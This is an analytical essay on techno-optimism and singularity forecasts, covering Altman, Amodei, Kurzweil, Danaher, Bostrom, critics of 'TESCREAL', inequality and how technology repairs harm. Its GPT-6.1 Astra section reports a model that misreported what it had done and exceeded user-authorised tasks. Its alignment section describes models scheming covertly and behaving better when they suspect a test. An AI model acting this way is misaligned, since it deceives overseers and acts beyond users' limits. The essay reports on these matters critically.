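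Sam Altman of OpenAI attaches more conditions. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), he predicts that AI will create enormous wealth, but warns that unless public policy adapts, "most people will end up worse off than they are today". Four years later, in *The Gentle Singularity*, he writes that abundant intelligence and energy could in theory give people anything else they want, adding "good governance" in brackets. He proposes that researchers first solve the alignment problem, which means making AI systems reliably pursue what people want over the long term, and that companies then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. AI companies haven't followed that order so far, since hundreds of millions of people already use their products and nobody claims to have solved alignment. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Altman is reassuring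 his readers about a future that will go badly by default.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, imagines the five to ten years after AI becomes smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He is most confident about medicine, because he thinks more talented researchers could make the most important biological discoveries at least ten times as fast. He is less confident about poverty, where corruption and weak institutions hinder progress. He hopes AI will favour democracy and peace but sees no strong reason to expect it, since AI can help both sides in a conflict and is well suited to propaganda and surveillance.

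Amodei sounded more worried in January 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that it is unclear whether human institutions are mature enough for the power they are about to receive. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he still insisted he was optimistic about how people would handle it.

In Noahpinion's *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, the economics writer Noah Smith separates the belief that technology will keep advancing from the belief that its advance will be good. A person can hold either belief actively, thinking the outcome depends on the right policies, or passively, thinking it will happen anyway. In these terms, Andreessen is active about progress, which he wants people to accelerate, and largely passive about its benefits, which he expects markets to spread. Altman and Amodei come close to the opposite view, since both think AI will advance anyway but that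 a good outcome will take deliberate effort.

### The record on health and poverty

The second premise has the best evidence. The United Nations estimates that 93 of every 1,000 children born in 1990 died before age five, compared with 37 in 2023. By the World Bank's measure, more than a third of the world's people lived in extreme poverty in 1990 and fewer than a tenth in 2019. Amodei also cites the eradication of smallpox in the 1970s and the East Asian economies that grew by about 10 percent a year in the late twentieth century.

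Richer people usually live longer, so these figures alone don't show that technology is responsible. In *The Changing Relation between Mortality and Level of Economic Development* (1975), the demographer Samuel Preston compared countries with the same real income in different decades. A country in the 1960s had a higher life expectancy than an equally rich country in the 1930s. Preston estimated that 75 to 90 percent of the worldwide gain between those decades came from factors other than growth in countries' own incomes. Vaccines, antibiotics, insecticides and public-health campaigns are the obvious candidates.

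This strongly supports the view that knowledge improves lives, because a poor country can use a vaccine it could not have afforded to invent. It also counts against Andreessen's claim that everything good comes from growth. Countries made most of their gains in life expectancy without first becoming richer, often through the work of governments and international agencies. He could reply that growth elsewhere paid for the discoveries, but people still had to decide to share them.

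The size of the gains also bears little relation to the growth of computing. At Nordhaus's average rate, the price-performance of computers rose about ten-billion-fold between 1950 and 2000, while world life expectancy rose from about 46 years to 66. Nobody would expect the two to rise by the same factor, but the comparison shows that we can't use a curve of calculations per dollar to predict how much lives will improve.

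Improvements can also take a long time to reach most people. Altman cites the industrial revolution as a reason to expect workers to adapt to AI. The economic historian Robert Allen, in *Engels' Pause* (2009), estimates that output per British worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. Between 1840 and 1900, wages grew faster than output per worker. Altman is therefore right about the long run, but the faster wage growth came too late for someone who started work in 1780.

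Past benefits are weaker evidence of future ones if the technology itself is changing. *techno humanism is techno optimism for the 21st century*, a reply to Andreessen, compares simple techno-optimism with early economic theories, which were often right for their time but sometimes disastrously wrong later. The essay accepts much of his case about the past, but argues that the case is now out of date because technology has become so powerful.

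### Danaher's modest defence

*Techno-optimism: an analysis, an evaluation and a modest defence* (2022), by the philosopher John Danaher, defines techno-optimism as a belief that technology helps the good prevail. The belief can be strong or weak, can cover all technology or only some kinds, and can hold that technology needs a lot of help to do so or very little.

Danaher considers five criticisms of techno-optimism. Optimists may value the wrong things. People may get used to each improvement and feel no better off than before. The gains may not last, because they use up resources or damage the environment. The optimism may be irrational. And technology may not be enough without changes in politics and institutions.

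Danaher thinks optimists can partly answer some of these criticisms. They can reply to the treadmill objection, for example, that a parent used to antibiotics is still better off if her child survives an infection, whether or not she feels happier than her grandmother did. But he concludes that the strong forms of techno-optimism are indefensible, because nobody has good enough evidence that technology will make the good prevail whatever people do.

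The version he defends is that people working together can make the good prevail with the help of technology, provided that they build institutions that choose and direct it well. Believing this can help make it true, because people are more likely to make an effort if they think it will matter, just as a town is more likely to build a flood wall if its people believe they can keep the water out.

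Danaher's argument is a good reason for effort, but it doesn't support a forecast, because people's confidence isn't evidence of how large their problems will be. Kurzweil could accept the argument and still have no evidence that by 2045 people will have built the institutions it requires. Altman's and Amodei's conditions fit the argument better than Kurzweil's forecast does.

Danaher's definition also has a weakness, because it requires a judgment about whether the good will outweigh the bad in the world as a whole. Most people would call someone an optimist if she expected technology to improve life greatly, even if she had no opinion about that overall balance. A more practical test is whether people should welcome a technology, given all its possible results and how likely each one is. Suppose a machine has a 90 percent chance of doubling everyone's income and a 10 percent chance of killing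 everyone. The good result is much more likely, but few people would agree to switch the machine on. An argument for optimism is therefore incomplete if it considers only the most probable outcome.

### Who receives the gains

Suppose 100 people live in a town and each earns $10,000 a year. One buys a machine that brings in $1 million a year, and the others earn what they did before.

| | Before | After |
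|---|---|---|
| Income of each of the 99 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Income of the machine's owner | $10,000 | $1,010,000 |
| Total income | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Average income | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Median income | $10,000 | $10,000 |

If all the growth in income goes to one person in 100, total and average income can double while the other 99 gain nothing. The number of calculations a dollar buys is an even worse guide to who benefits, because it leaves out who has the dollar, who owns the machines and what the owners use them for.

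Andreessen makes the serious reply that technology lowers prices, which helps everyone who buys things. If the machine also halved every price in the town, the other 99 people could buy twice as much with the same income. He cites Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2 percent of the value they create, and concludes that innovation is "philanthropic" by a ratio of 50 to 1.

Nordhaus's estimate, from *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), covers the United States between 1948 and 2001. It is good evidence that inventors and their companies didn't keep most of the benefit. But the other 98 percent is a total for society, and it doesn't show how that benefit was divided among people. Cheaper goods may not make up for the lost wages of a worker replaced by a machine. The ratio could also be different for AI if a few companies controlled the best systems and faced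 little competition.

Falling prices help people only to the extent that they buy the things that get cheaper. Suppose a family spends 10 percent of its budget on computers, phones and entertainment, and 35 percent on housing. If the price of the first group halves every two years, it falls by a factor of 32 in a decade and saves the family about 9.7 percent of its original budget. If housing costs rise by 3 percent a year over the same period, they add about 12 percent of the original budget, so the family's total bill ends up about 2 percent higher.

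Altman recognises this problem. In his 2021 essay he notes that televisions and computers have become cheaper in America while housing, healthcare and higher education have become much more expensive. He expects robots to bring these costs down too, but he also proposes taxing large companies and privately held land at 2.5 percent of their value each year and dividing the proceeds among all adult citizens.

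His figures are easy to check. American companies were worth about 50 trillion dollars and private land about 30 trillion. He assumes that both double in ten years and that the tax then lowers their value by 15 percent. The payment to each of 250 million adults would be

$$\frac{0.025 \times 0.85 \times 2 \times 80\ \text{trillion}}{250\ \text{million}} = 13{,}600 \text{ dollars a year}$$

This agrees with Altman's rounded figure of 13,500 dollars, which was about a quarter of what a typical full-time American worker earned in 2021. Whether someone without a job could live well on it depends almost entirely on prices. If the price of everything halved every two years, as his title suggests, after ten years the payment would buy what more than 400,000 dollars bought at the start. If computing alone fell in price that fast, the payment would still be a modest income.

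The plan also needs a legislature to pass the tax. Altman calls the technological revolution unstoppable, but his essay gives no reason to think the tax is inevitable. On his forecast, it is therefore less certain that the benefits will be spread than that technology will create them.

The gap between countries is larger still. Amodei puts output per person at about 2,000 dollars in sub-Saharan Africa and 75,000 in the United States, and says it would be "a terrible moral failure" if AI mainly helped the rich world. In what he calls a dream scenario, poor countries would grow by 20 percent a year and sub-Saharan Africa would reach China's present level in five to ten years. At that rate, 2,000 dollars becomes about 5,000 after five years and 12,400 after ten, so reaching China's level would take the full ten years, even if the population didn't grow. Reaching the present American level would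 take about 20. No large region has grown that fast for so long, and Amodei says it won't happen by default.

### Whether technology repairs its own damage

Many of the optimists' examples of repair are sound. In 1974 chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, the gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. Companies developed substitutes, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. But the substitutes replaced chlorofluorocarbons worldwide because governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the old gases.

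Leaded petrol is a less encouraging case. Oil companies began selling it in 1923 to stop engines from knocking, although engineers already knew that ethanol could do this too. Lead damages children's brains, but the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars didn't stop until 2021. The world had a technical solution for most of a century and didn't fully use it, because lead was cheap and profitable.

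Andreessen also points out that American carbon emissions per person are lower than they were 100 years ago. But the climate responds to total emissions, which have more than doubled because the population has roughly tripled. Technology has made each person's energy use cleaner, but it has not yet repaired the harm to the climate.

Even reliable repair can fall behind. Suppose the harm that technology does each year doubles every $D$ years, and that people always repair it after a delay of $L$ years. The share of all past harm that remains unrepaired is then

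$$1 - 2^{-L/D}$$

If harm doubles every ten years and repair takes 20, three-quarters of all the harm ever done is unrepaired at any given time, and the amount of unrepaired harm doubles every decade. To stop that growth, people would have to shorten the delay about as fast as the harm increased. AI might help by speeding up research, but it wouldn't speed up a treaty or a court case by the same factor.

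Some harm can't be repaired. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white or grey, meaning beneficial or mixed. A black ball is a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have never drawn one, but only a civilisation that hasn't drawn one can look back on its record. If each of 100 new technologies carried an independent 1 percent risk of irreversible disaster, the chance of avoiding disaster every time would be about 37 percent.

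Kurzweil takes such dangers seriously, so he wants defences to advance faster than threats. His plan is reasonable for viruses, where a vaccine can protect people without being more dangerous than the disease. It is harder to apply to a machine that is more intelligent than its makers. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that no purely technical strategy would work against hostile superintelligent AI, because a greater intelligence would always find a way around the defences of a lesser one. The argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth premise.

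### Which people are "us"?

Kurzweil expects AI to have good values mainly because he thinks it will be part of human bodies and brains. He writes that "it will reflect our values because it will be us". In *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* (2005), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, asks which people "us" refers to. He expects the wealthy and powerful to get the technology first and to decide whether everyone else gets it later.

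Hibbard points out that the same argument would justify leaving nuclear weapons unregulated, since people build and control them and they too reflect "our" values. Kurzweil thought an open free market was the best way to give AI human values, yet in October 2005 he and Bill Joy argued in the New York Times against publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. Hibbard thinks AI is more dangerous than a virus and needs at least as much public control.

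He also doubts that merging with machines would preserve respect between people. If those who could afford it became far more intelligent, the gap between them and others might exceed the present gap between people and their pets, which people treat with affection but not as equals.

Another difficulty is that Kurzweil's own timetable puts human-level AI before the first links between brains and computers. For a while, machines would be as intelligent as people without being part of them, so their values would have to come from a source other than a merger with humans.

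In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom argues that a machine could be highly intelligent without having good values. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A machine with that skill could use it to cure malaria or to manufacture as many paperclips as possible, and becoming more skilful wouldn't give it a reason to change its goal.

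Some philosophers argue that a superintelligence would discover moral truths and that anyone who really understands such truths will want to act on them. Bostrom answers that a machine could know what is right and not care, or could be extremely good at planning but lack whatever understanding produces moral motivation. His answer seems right for predicting a machine's behavior, since planning skill alone is enough to make it dangerous.

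But the orthogonality thesis is only that capable machines could have bad goals, not that they are likely to. Engineers don't choose a machine's goals at random. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of moral judgements, and companies then train them further to be helpful and honest. A defender of Kurzweil could therefore say that machines will inherit human values through training even if nobody merges with them. The thesis can't refute this, but it does mean that someone has to check whether a capable machine has those values.

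Hibbard proposed designing machines that don't want to get around human safeguards. He thought this would be very difficult but necessary, and criticised Kurzweil for dismissing technical solutions too quickly.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

A decision by OpenAI in September 2026 gives some evidence about whether greater capability brings better conduct. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the company cancelled the model's planned October release because internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests the model gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks that users had authorised without asking them first.

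GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at completing complex tasks, but it sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* suggests how the two may be connected. OpenAI had reduced what it calls "model laziness", in which a model stops before it has finished the job. A model that keeps going when it meets an obstacle is more useful, but the obstacle is sometimes a limit the user wanted it to respect. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the right balance was hard to find.

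The case shows that a more capable model can behave worse by its makers' own standards, which refutes the idea that good conduct follows automatically from capability. It doesn't show that conduct usually gets worse as models improve, because it concerns one model and the reports give no figures for how often the problems occurred. It also doesn't show that the model had goals of its own, because training that rewarded finishing tasks more than staying within limits could produce the same behaviour.

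An optimist can also point out that OpenAI's testing worked this time, finding the problem before the public could use the model, and that the company cancelled a product despite what it would lose. People chose to run the tests and to cancel the product, as Danaher's version of optimism would require.

### What alignment methods have achieved

Training can greatly improve how models behave. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had people compare pairs of answers, then trained the language model GPT-3 to produce answers like the ones they preferred. People preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original model with 175 billion. When a task required a model to use only the information provided, the trained models made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with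 41 percent for the original. The method, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, helped turn language models into products that ordinary people could use.

Researchers have since tried to train models not to deceive. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, taught two models to reason about written rules against secretly breaking instructions or hiding information. In tests designed to elicit such covert actions, the rate fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent for the smaller o4-mini.

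A thirtyfold reduction is impressive, but it may overstate how much the models improved. After the training, they more often reasoned that they were being tested, and the researchers found evidence that this made them behave better. They could behave worse when they don't suspect a test. A year later, OpenAI found more deception in GPT-6.1 Astra than in the model before it, so such improvements evidently don't carry over automatically to the next model. Small failure rates also matter more as use grows. A model that failed in 0.4 percent of tasks would fail 4,000 times in a million.

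None of these methods determines whose values a model should learn. Altman gives social media feeds as an example of misaligned AI, because they exploit people's short-term impulses against their long-term wishes. But the feeds do roughly what their owners want, which is to keep people scrolling. In the 2022 experiment, the model learned the values of the roughly 40 contractors who judged the answers and of OpenAI, which hired and instructed them. The contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time.

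## The charge that the forecasts express an ideology

Critics who say that Kurzweil's forecasts express an ideology, meaning a set of beliefs and values that its holders mistake for fact, often make two objections at once. They think the forecasts are wrong, and they dislike what others do with them. Either objection can hold without the other, since a false forecast may do no harm and people can misuse a true one.

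### People as patterns of information

Lanier (2000), in *One Half a Manifesto*, describes six beliefs that he thinks many of his fellow computer scientists hold. He calls them "cybernetic totalism":

1. Patterns of information are the best way to understand reality.
2. People are nothing more than such patterns.
3. Subjective experience doesn't exist or doesn't matter.
4. Something like Darwin's theory explains all creativity and culture.
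5. Moore's law will make software better as well as faster.
6. Computers will soon take control of matter and life, perhaps around 2020.

Lanier thinks that describing a person as a pattern of information can be useful and even beautiful, but he objects to colleagues who treat it as the only correct description and believe that science has established this.

Kurzweil openly holds a version of the second belief. He calls his position "patternism", and Fisher and Severini summarise it as the view that underlying patterns are the ultimate reality of the self and the universe. No experiment could confirm this view, but most of his forecast doesn't depend on it. A machine could design chips or cure a disease whether or not people are patterns. The belief matters for the merger, because a person who moves her mind to a computer survives the move only if she is a pattern. In Edge's *One Half an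 Argument*, Kurzweil agrees with Lanier that it is a mistake to deny or dismiss subjective experience.

Lanier also writes that AI is better understood as "a belief system instead of a technology". He thinks a computer could pass the Turing test because people had lowered their standards rather than because the machine had become intelligent. For example, he says Americans borrow money they don't need to improve the credit ratings that crude programs calculate. Jones and Bergen's 2025 experiment limits how much lowered standards can explain. Their judges took GPT-4.5 for the human far more often than they did ELIZA, so people can still tell a good imitation from a poor one. A slow change in what everyone expects from conversation would be harder to detect.

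Lanier's objection to the technical forecast is about software, and he asks readers to judge it separately. In 1990 his laptop took about an hour to index its files. By 2000 he had a much faster laptop, but indexing took all night. One reason was that the capacity of disks had grown faster than the speed of the connections to them. If a disk holds 100 times as much and the computer can read it only ten times as fast, reading the whole disk takes ten times as long. Lanier saw no evidence that Moore's law could overcome such problems without unforeseen new ideas.

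That was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2000. Trained neural networks have since weakened it, because they acquire skills that no programmer knew how to write down. A defender of Lanier could say that the methods for training them were the new ideas he had asked for. Either way, the answer depends on progress in software, not on whether people are patterns.

### Salvation by machine

In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble looks for much older beliefs behind modern engineering. He starts with the ninth-century philosopher John Scotus Eriugena, who thought the practical arts could help people recover the likeness to God that Adam had lost. Noble follows this hope through medieval monks and Francis Bacon to the builders of rockets and AI. He thinks it helps explain why engineers put so much effort into escaping the human condition and so little into meeting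 ordinary needs.

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compares the forecasts with apocalyptic scriptures. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) names three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief: people feel alienated in this world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to live there in purified bodies. Geraci and Robinson say that Moravec and Kurzweil borrow the structure of their claims from this tradition, which includes the Book of Revelation and two Jewish texts, 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch.

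The parallels are easy to see. Kurzweil calls the human body "version 1.0" and complains that it is frail. He expects people to replace it with something better, and he expects intelligence to fill the universe. When documentary makers asked him whether God exists, he answered, "Not yet".

Geraci writes in *Engineering Prophecies* that these connections make the forecasts less credible, since no apocalyptic vision has yet come true, but he adds that Kurzweil and Moravec can point to real technical achievements. Those achievements matter more than the forecasts' resemblance to apocalyptic visions. Georges Lemaître, who proposed that the universe began from a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest, and some physicists distrusted his idea partly because it sounded like Genesis. Astronomers later found strong evidence for a hot, dense beginning. Human flight also appeared in myth, in the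 Greek story of Icarus, long before it became possible.

Where an idea came from can still affect how much weight to give the people who believe it. Suppose a reader thinks a forecast has an even chance of being right and then learns that an expert endorses it. If experts endorse 80 percent of true forecasts and 20 percent of false ones, the chance rises to 80 percent. But if they long for the forecast to be true, they might endorse 90 percent of true forecasts of this kind and 75 percent of false ones. The chance then rises only to

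$$\frac{0.90}{0.90 + 0.75} \approx 55 \text{ percent}$$

If the hope of salvation attracts people to the singularity, the number of believers is poor evidence that it will happen. But their hope does not make measurements of chip prices any less reliable.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom avoided Kurzweil's argument from exponential growth and relied on polls about when human-level AI would arrive. Fisher and Severini doubt that this made his estimate independent of the singularity movement. People who answer such a poll probably already take the subject seriously. In the polls Bostrom used, about 68 percent of respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run, and the response rate in the more recent survey was 31 percent.

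### From "if" to "then"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann is more concerned with how people argue from a forecast than with why they believe it. In *If and Then* (2007), he describes an error he calls "foreshortening of the conditional". A writer first says that a technology would raise an ethical problem if it arrived, but by the end of the sentence treats the technology as inevitable and the problem as urgent.

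Ageing is his clearest example. If a treatment could stop ageing, withholding it might amount to murder. Some advocates go from this reasonable thought to the view that anyone who doubts the research is complicit in murder, although nobody has shown that such a treatment is possible. Andreessen skips the same step when he claims that slowing AI is "a form of murder".

Nordmann thinks that exponential graphs make the slide easier, because "if present trends continue" starts to sound like a guarantee. He quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on brain implants and other links between brains and computers. Paralysed patients could communicate 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 a few years later, and according to the minutes, similar progress might bring them to the speed of natural speech by 2020. If the increase took four years, the rate doubled about every 11 months. At that pace it would have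 matched speech by about 2012, so the 2020 date already allowed for a slowdown. Even 2020 was too early, as the implant that researchers reported in 2023 let a patient speak only 62 words a minute, less than half the usual speed.

Nordmann's main complaint is that ethical concern is scarce and that people waste it on implausible futures. Ethicists debated mind-reading machines while doctors were already treating patients with deep brain stimulation, in which electrodes in the brain can alter movement and mood. He thought ethicists should have focused on this treatment instead.

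One can reply that a remote danger may deserve attention if it is large enough. The expected benefit of working on a problem early is

$$p \times H \times r$$

where $p$ is the chance that the problem arises, $H$ is the number of people it would harm and $r$ is the share of them whom early work would protect. Suppose a future technology has a 1 percent chance of harming 100 million people, and early work would protect 1 percent of them. The expected benefit is 10,000 people. If the same effort would protect 0.5 percent of a million people whom an existing technology is harming now, the benefit is 5,000. The future problem should come first. But if its chance is really 0.1 percent, the benefit falls to 1,000 and the present problem should come first.

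The calculation justifies some preparation for unlikely events, but it also supports Nordmann's demand for evidence, because using it requires an estimate of $p$. He criticises Bostrom for trying to do without one. In 2006 Bostrom wrote that assuming AI to be impossible or thousands of years away was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite, and that people should therefore consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann rightly objects that ignorance doesn't make two outcomes equally likely, but Bostrom needed only a chance large enough to matter, and his advice looks better now than it did in 2006.

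Mental privacy is another case where a speculative concern became practical. Nordmann's examples of foreshortening include a 2006 conference where lawyers and data-protection experts discussed the privacy of thoughts that scientists might one day read from brain images. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (2025), Erin Kunz and colleagues decoded sentences that people with implants only imagined saying, with up to 74 percent accuracy. To stop the device from revealing private thoughts, they tested a password that the user has to think before decoding begins. The lawyers had identified a real problem 19 years early, but the solution came from engineers who knew how the device worked, which fits Nordmann's view that ethics is most useful close to the technology.

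He welcomes speculation about imaginary cases that helps people understand themselves, as long as nobody treats the cases as predictions. Grunwald, in *Explorative Nanophilosophy*, similarly thinks speculation has a place, provided the people speculating make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on. Michelfelder (2011), in *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines*, goes further and argues that speculation can raise values and questions people would otherwise miss.

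Nordmann also says that people should examine a vision of the future if it guides research that already has funding. In 2007 few AI projects met this test. Today several of the largest AI companies say they are trying to build general AI or superintelligence, so by Nordmann's standard their goal deserves ethical scrutiny now, whether or not they reach it.

### Seven movements and eugenics

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, trace the forecasts to eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children. Their 2024 paper uses TESCREAL, an acronym they coined, for seven overlapping movements:

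| Movement | Main idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should exceed their biological limits |
| Extropianism | An early, strongly libertarian form of transhumanism |
| Singularitarianism | A singularity is coming, and people should help it go well |
| Cosmism | Intelligence should spread through space |
| Rationalism | People should learn to reason more accurately |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence to do the most good they can |
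| Longtermism | The welfare of future generations is a key moral priority |

*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, summarises their case. They argue that the values behind the race to build general AI are rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They say that racism, ableism and other attitudes of the old eugenicists are still widespread among the people building it, and that these people harm marginalised groups while speaking of "benefiting humanity".

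Some of the history is well documented. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay and became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. In a 2002 paper on threats to human survival, Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children. He added that other developments would probably make the issue irrelevant, because evolution is so slow.

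Transhumanists answer the comparison with eugenics by saying that they defend individual choice, whereas American states forcibly sterilised more than 60,000 people. This difference is important, but it doesn't answer the whole criticism. Someone still has to decide which traits count as improvements, and parents who choose freely could all favour the same ones. Huxley's career gives readers a reason to ask whose idea of a better human being the forecasters have in mind, though it isn't evidence about whether machines will surpass people by 2045.

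Critics also dispute the grouping. Andreessen wants to speed up AI, while Yudkowsky, a leading rationalist, called in 2023 for governments to stop large training runs, by force if necessary. Placing both men in the same "bundle" therefore does not show what policies they support. Torres argues that accelerationists such as Andreessen and effective altruists nevertheless have "more or less identical" visions of the distant future. Both claims can be true, because people who want the same future can disagree about how fast it is safe to pursue it. Globaia, which publishes a digest of the paper, notes that many people working on AI don't know how close they are to these movements and that not everyone associated with them holds every view.

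*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the same method to the critics, tracing what Gebru and Torres say about hopes for a coming paradise to theological and ideological debates of the early and middle twentieth century. If an idea's origins could discredit it, their criticism would be discredited too.

One of their arguments doesn't depend on ancestry. In an abstract that the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, they say that engineers can test a system built for a specific purpose but can't properly test an undefined one such as general AI. A tester can check whether a program that reads X-rays finds tumours, whereas nobody can list everything a general system might do. Developers can still test for particular dangers, as OpenAI did before it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, but a successful test covers only the behaviour the testers thought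 to look for.

### Who benefits from the forecast

Adam Becker, a science writer with a doctorate in astrophysics, asks who gains when people believe such forecasts. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), he argues that technology billionaires favour a future of superintelligence and space colonies because it makes their companies' growth look like a moral duty, turns political problems into technical ones that their companies can offer to solve, and promises an escape from death.

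Becker thinks much of the science is wrong as well. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, argues that people must move into space because the Earth can't support growing energy use for much longer. Becker replies that such growth would soon outrun the resources of space too. The world uses about 20 trillion watts, and the Sun produces about $3.8 \times 10^{26}$ watts. If energy use grew by 3 percent a year, it would equal the output of the Sun in about 1,000 years, and that of all the stars in the galaxy combined some 800 years later. This objection to unlimited growth doesn't depend on Bezos's wealth.

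A financial interest in a claim is a reason to check it more carefully, but doesn't prove it false. Vaccines work, even though their makers profit when people believe that they do. Several people with little to gain from the AI industry also expect machines to surpass humans. One of them is Walsh, who rejects the intelligence explosion but expects superhuman AI by the middle of the century.

Self-interest is also hard to test as an explanation for forecasts, because it can fit any statement. When AI executives promise abundance, critics can call it advertising, and when they warn of catastrophe, critics can call it boasting about the power of their products. Actions that go against a company's own interests are more informative. OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which is hard to explain as marketing alone. Becker's case is much stronger against a company that warns of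 catastrophe and changes nothing.

### Three questions that divide the experts

Fisher and Severini use a broader division that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. They call people who expect AI to change society profoundly "transformationalists", whether those people hope for the change or fear it. The sceptics on the other side are less united. Weak sceptics such as Modis make their own long-range forecasts but expect slower growth. Strong sceptics think long-range forecasts have little value. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, limited his estimate of AI's economic effects to ten years.

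According to Fisher and Severini, anyone who takes a side has to answer three questions that scientific proof can't settle:

1. Can a machine be intelligent, and could people recognise it if it were?
2. How far ahead can people sensibly predict technology, and how much history should they use?
3. Will innovation keep accelerating, hold steady or stagnate?

They describe the last question as a race between innovations and bottlenecks, the obstacles that each new advance has to overcome. If innovations grow faster than bottlenecks, progress accelerates towards a singularity. If both grow at the same rate, progress stays steady, and if bottlenecks grow faster, it stagnates.

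Their criticism applies to both camps. Modis treats S-curves as natural laws that govern almost anything that competes or grows. This works for an animal population with a limited food supply or for the percentage of people who use the internet. But history has no obvious maximum, so a forecaster who fits an S-curve to it has assumed the maximum the curve is supposed to show. Kurzweil makes a comparable assumption when he expects each exhausted technology to have a successor.

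The claim that technical knowledge can't settle these questions is too strong, at least for the third, whether innovations are outrunning bottlenecks. Bloom and colleagues measured how much research each advance in chips requires, and Cunningham and colleagues estimated how far better AI speeds up AI research. Both studies are partly about that question. Their answers are uncertain, but better data would improve them. Whether a machine is really intelligent also matters less for forecasting than it seems, since researchers can measure which tasks a machine performs without agreeing on a definition of intelligence.

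The second question is the hardest to answer with data. Two people may accept the same facts and still disagree about whether the past 50 years of computing or the whole history of life is the better guide to the next 20 years. Fisher and Severini want historians and philosophers to join these debates. They also say academics are partly to blame for the poor quality of the arguments, because academics dismissed the subject and left it to people in the technology industry.

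### Influence on money and policy

Noble, Gebru and Torres, and Becker all assume that these ideas influence what people build. The evidence is strongest for the early years of today's AI companies. In February 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding when few people took general AI seriously, and that he "was critical in the decision to start openai". Yudkowsky had spent years warning about the dangers of such machines, so this was nearly the opposite of the effect he wanted. Altman, Musk, Bill Gates and the investor Peter Thiel also endorsed Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, another warning.

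Donors have also supported organisations concerned with advanced AI. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism, granted OpenAI 30 million dollars in 2017. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave cryptocurrency worth about 665 million dollars to the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from AI. DAIR cites the seven trillion dollars that Altman reportedly hoped to raise for chips and other infrastructure. That figure shows the scale of his ambitions, but it isn't evidence that investors shared them.

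The forecasts' influence on policy can be traced in a few cases. Kurzweil testified about nanotechnology to a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2003. Later that year, Congress passed a law that authorised about 3.7 billion dollars for nanotechnology research and required officials to consider whether nanotechnology might be used to develop "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". The wording shows that the forecast had reached Congress, although Kurzweil wasn't its only advocate and the money was for nanotechnology in general.

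The United Nations responded even faster to a warning in 2023. In late May the Center for AI Safety published a statement, signed by many prominent researchers, that compared the risk of extinction from AI to that of nuclear war. Less than two weeks later, Secretary-General António Guterres proposed steps towards governing AI globally and presented them as a response to the scientists' warnings. Fisher and Severini complain that he treated the statement as the view of experts in general, when experts were deeply divided. But Guterres didn't need unanimity, because a government may reasonably prepare for a flood that only some of its engineers expect.

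The forecasts' influence on spending today is much harder to measure. The publisher of Geraci's book *Apocalyptic AI* says that such ideas have affected government research funding, but a publisher's description isn't evidence of how much. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta may be building data centres because they expect superintelligence, because customers want computing power now, or because they fear falling behind one another. Vinge predicted this fear in 1993, and it can motivate even a company whose managers reject the idea of a singularity.

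## Whether the growth of computing can be chosen, slowed or redirected

If computers keep getting faster because companies plan for it, those companies could plan something else. If the growth comes from a deeper process, as Kurzweil believes, people can do little except adapt. The history of Moore's law gives some support to both views.

### A prediction that became a schedule

Moore wrote an early version of his 1965 article as an internal document for his employer, Fairchild Semiconductor. According to the Computer History Museum's *Moore's Law@50*, he wanted to encourage Fairchild's customers to use the most advanced chips in their new computers. The forecast took years to become a target. Mollick (2006) reports in *Establishing Moore's Law* that Moore didn't think anyone had planned their business around the revised forecast he made in 1975.

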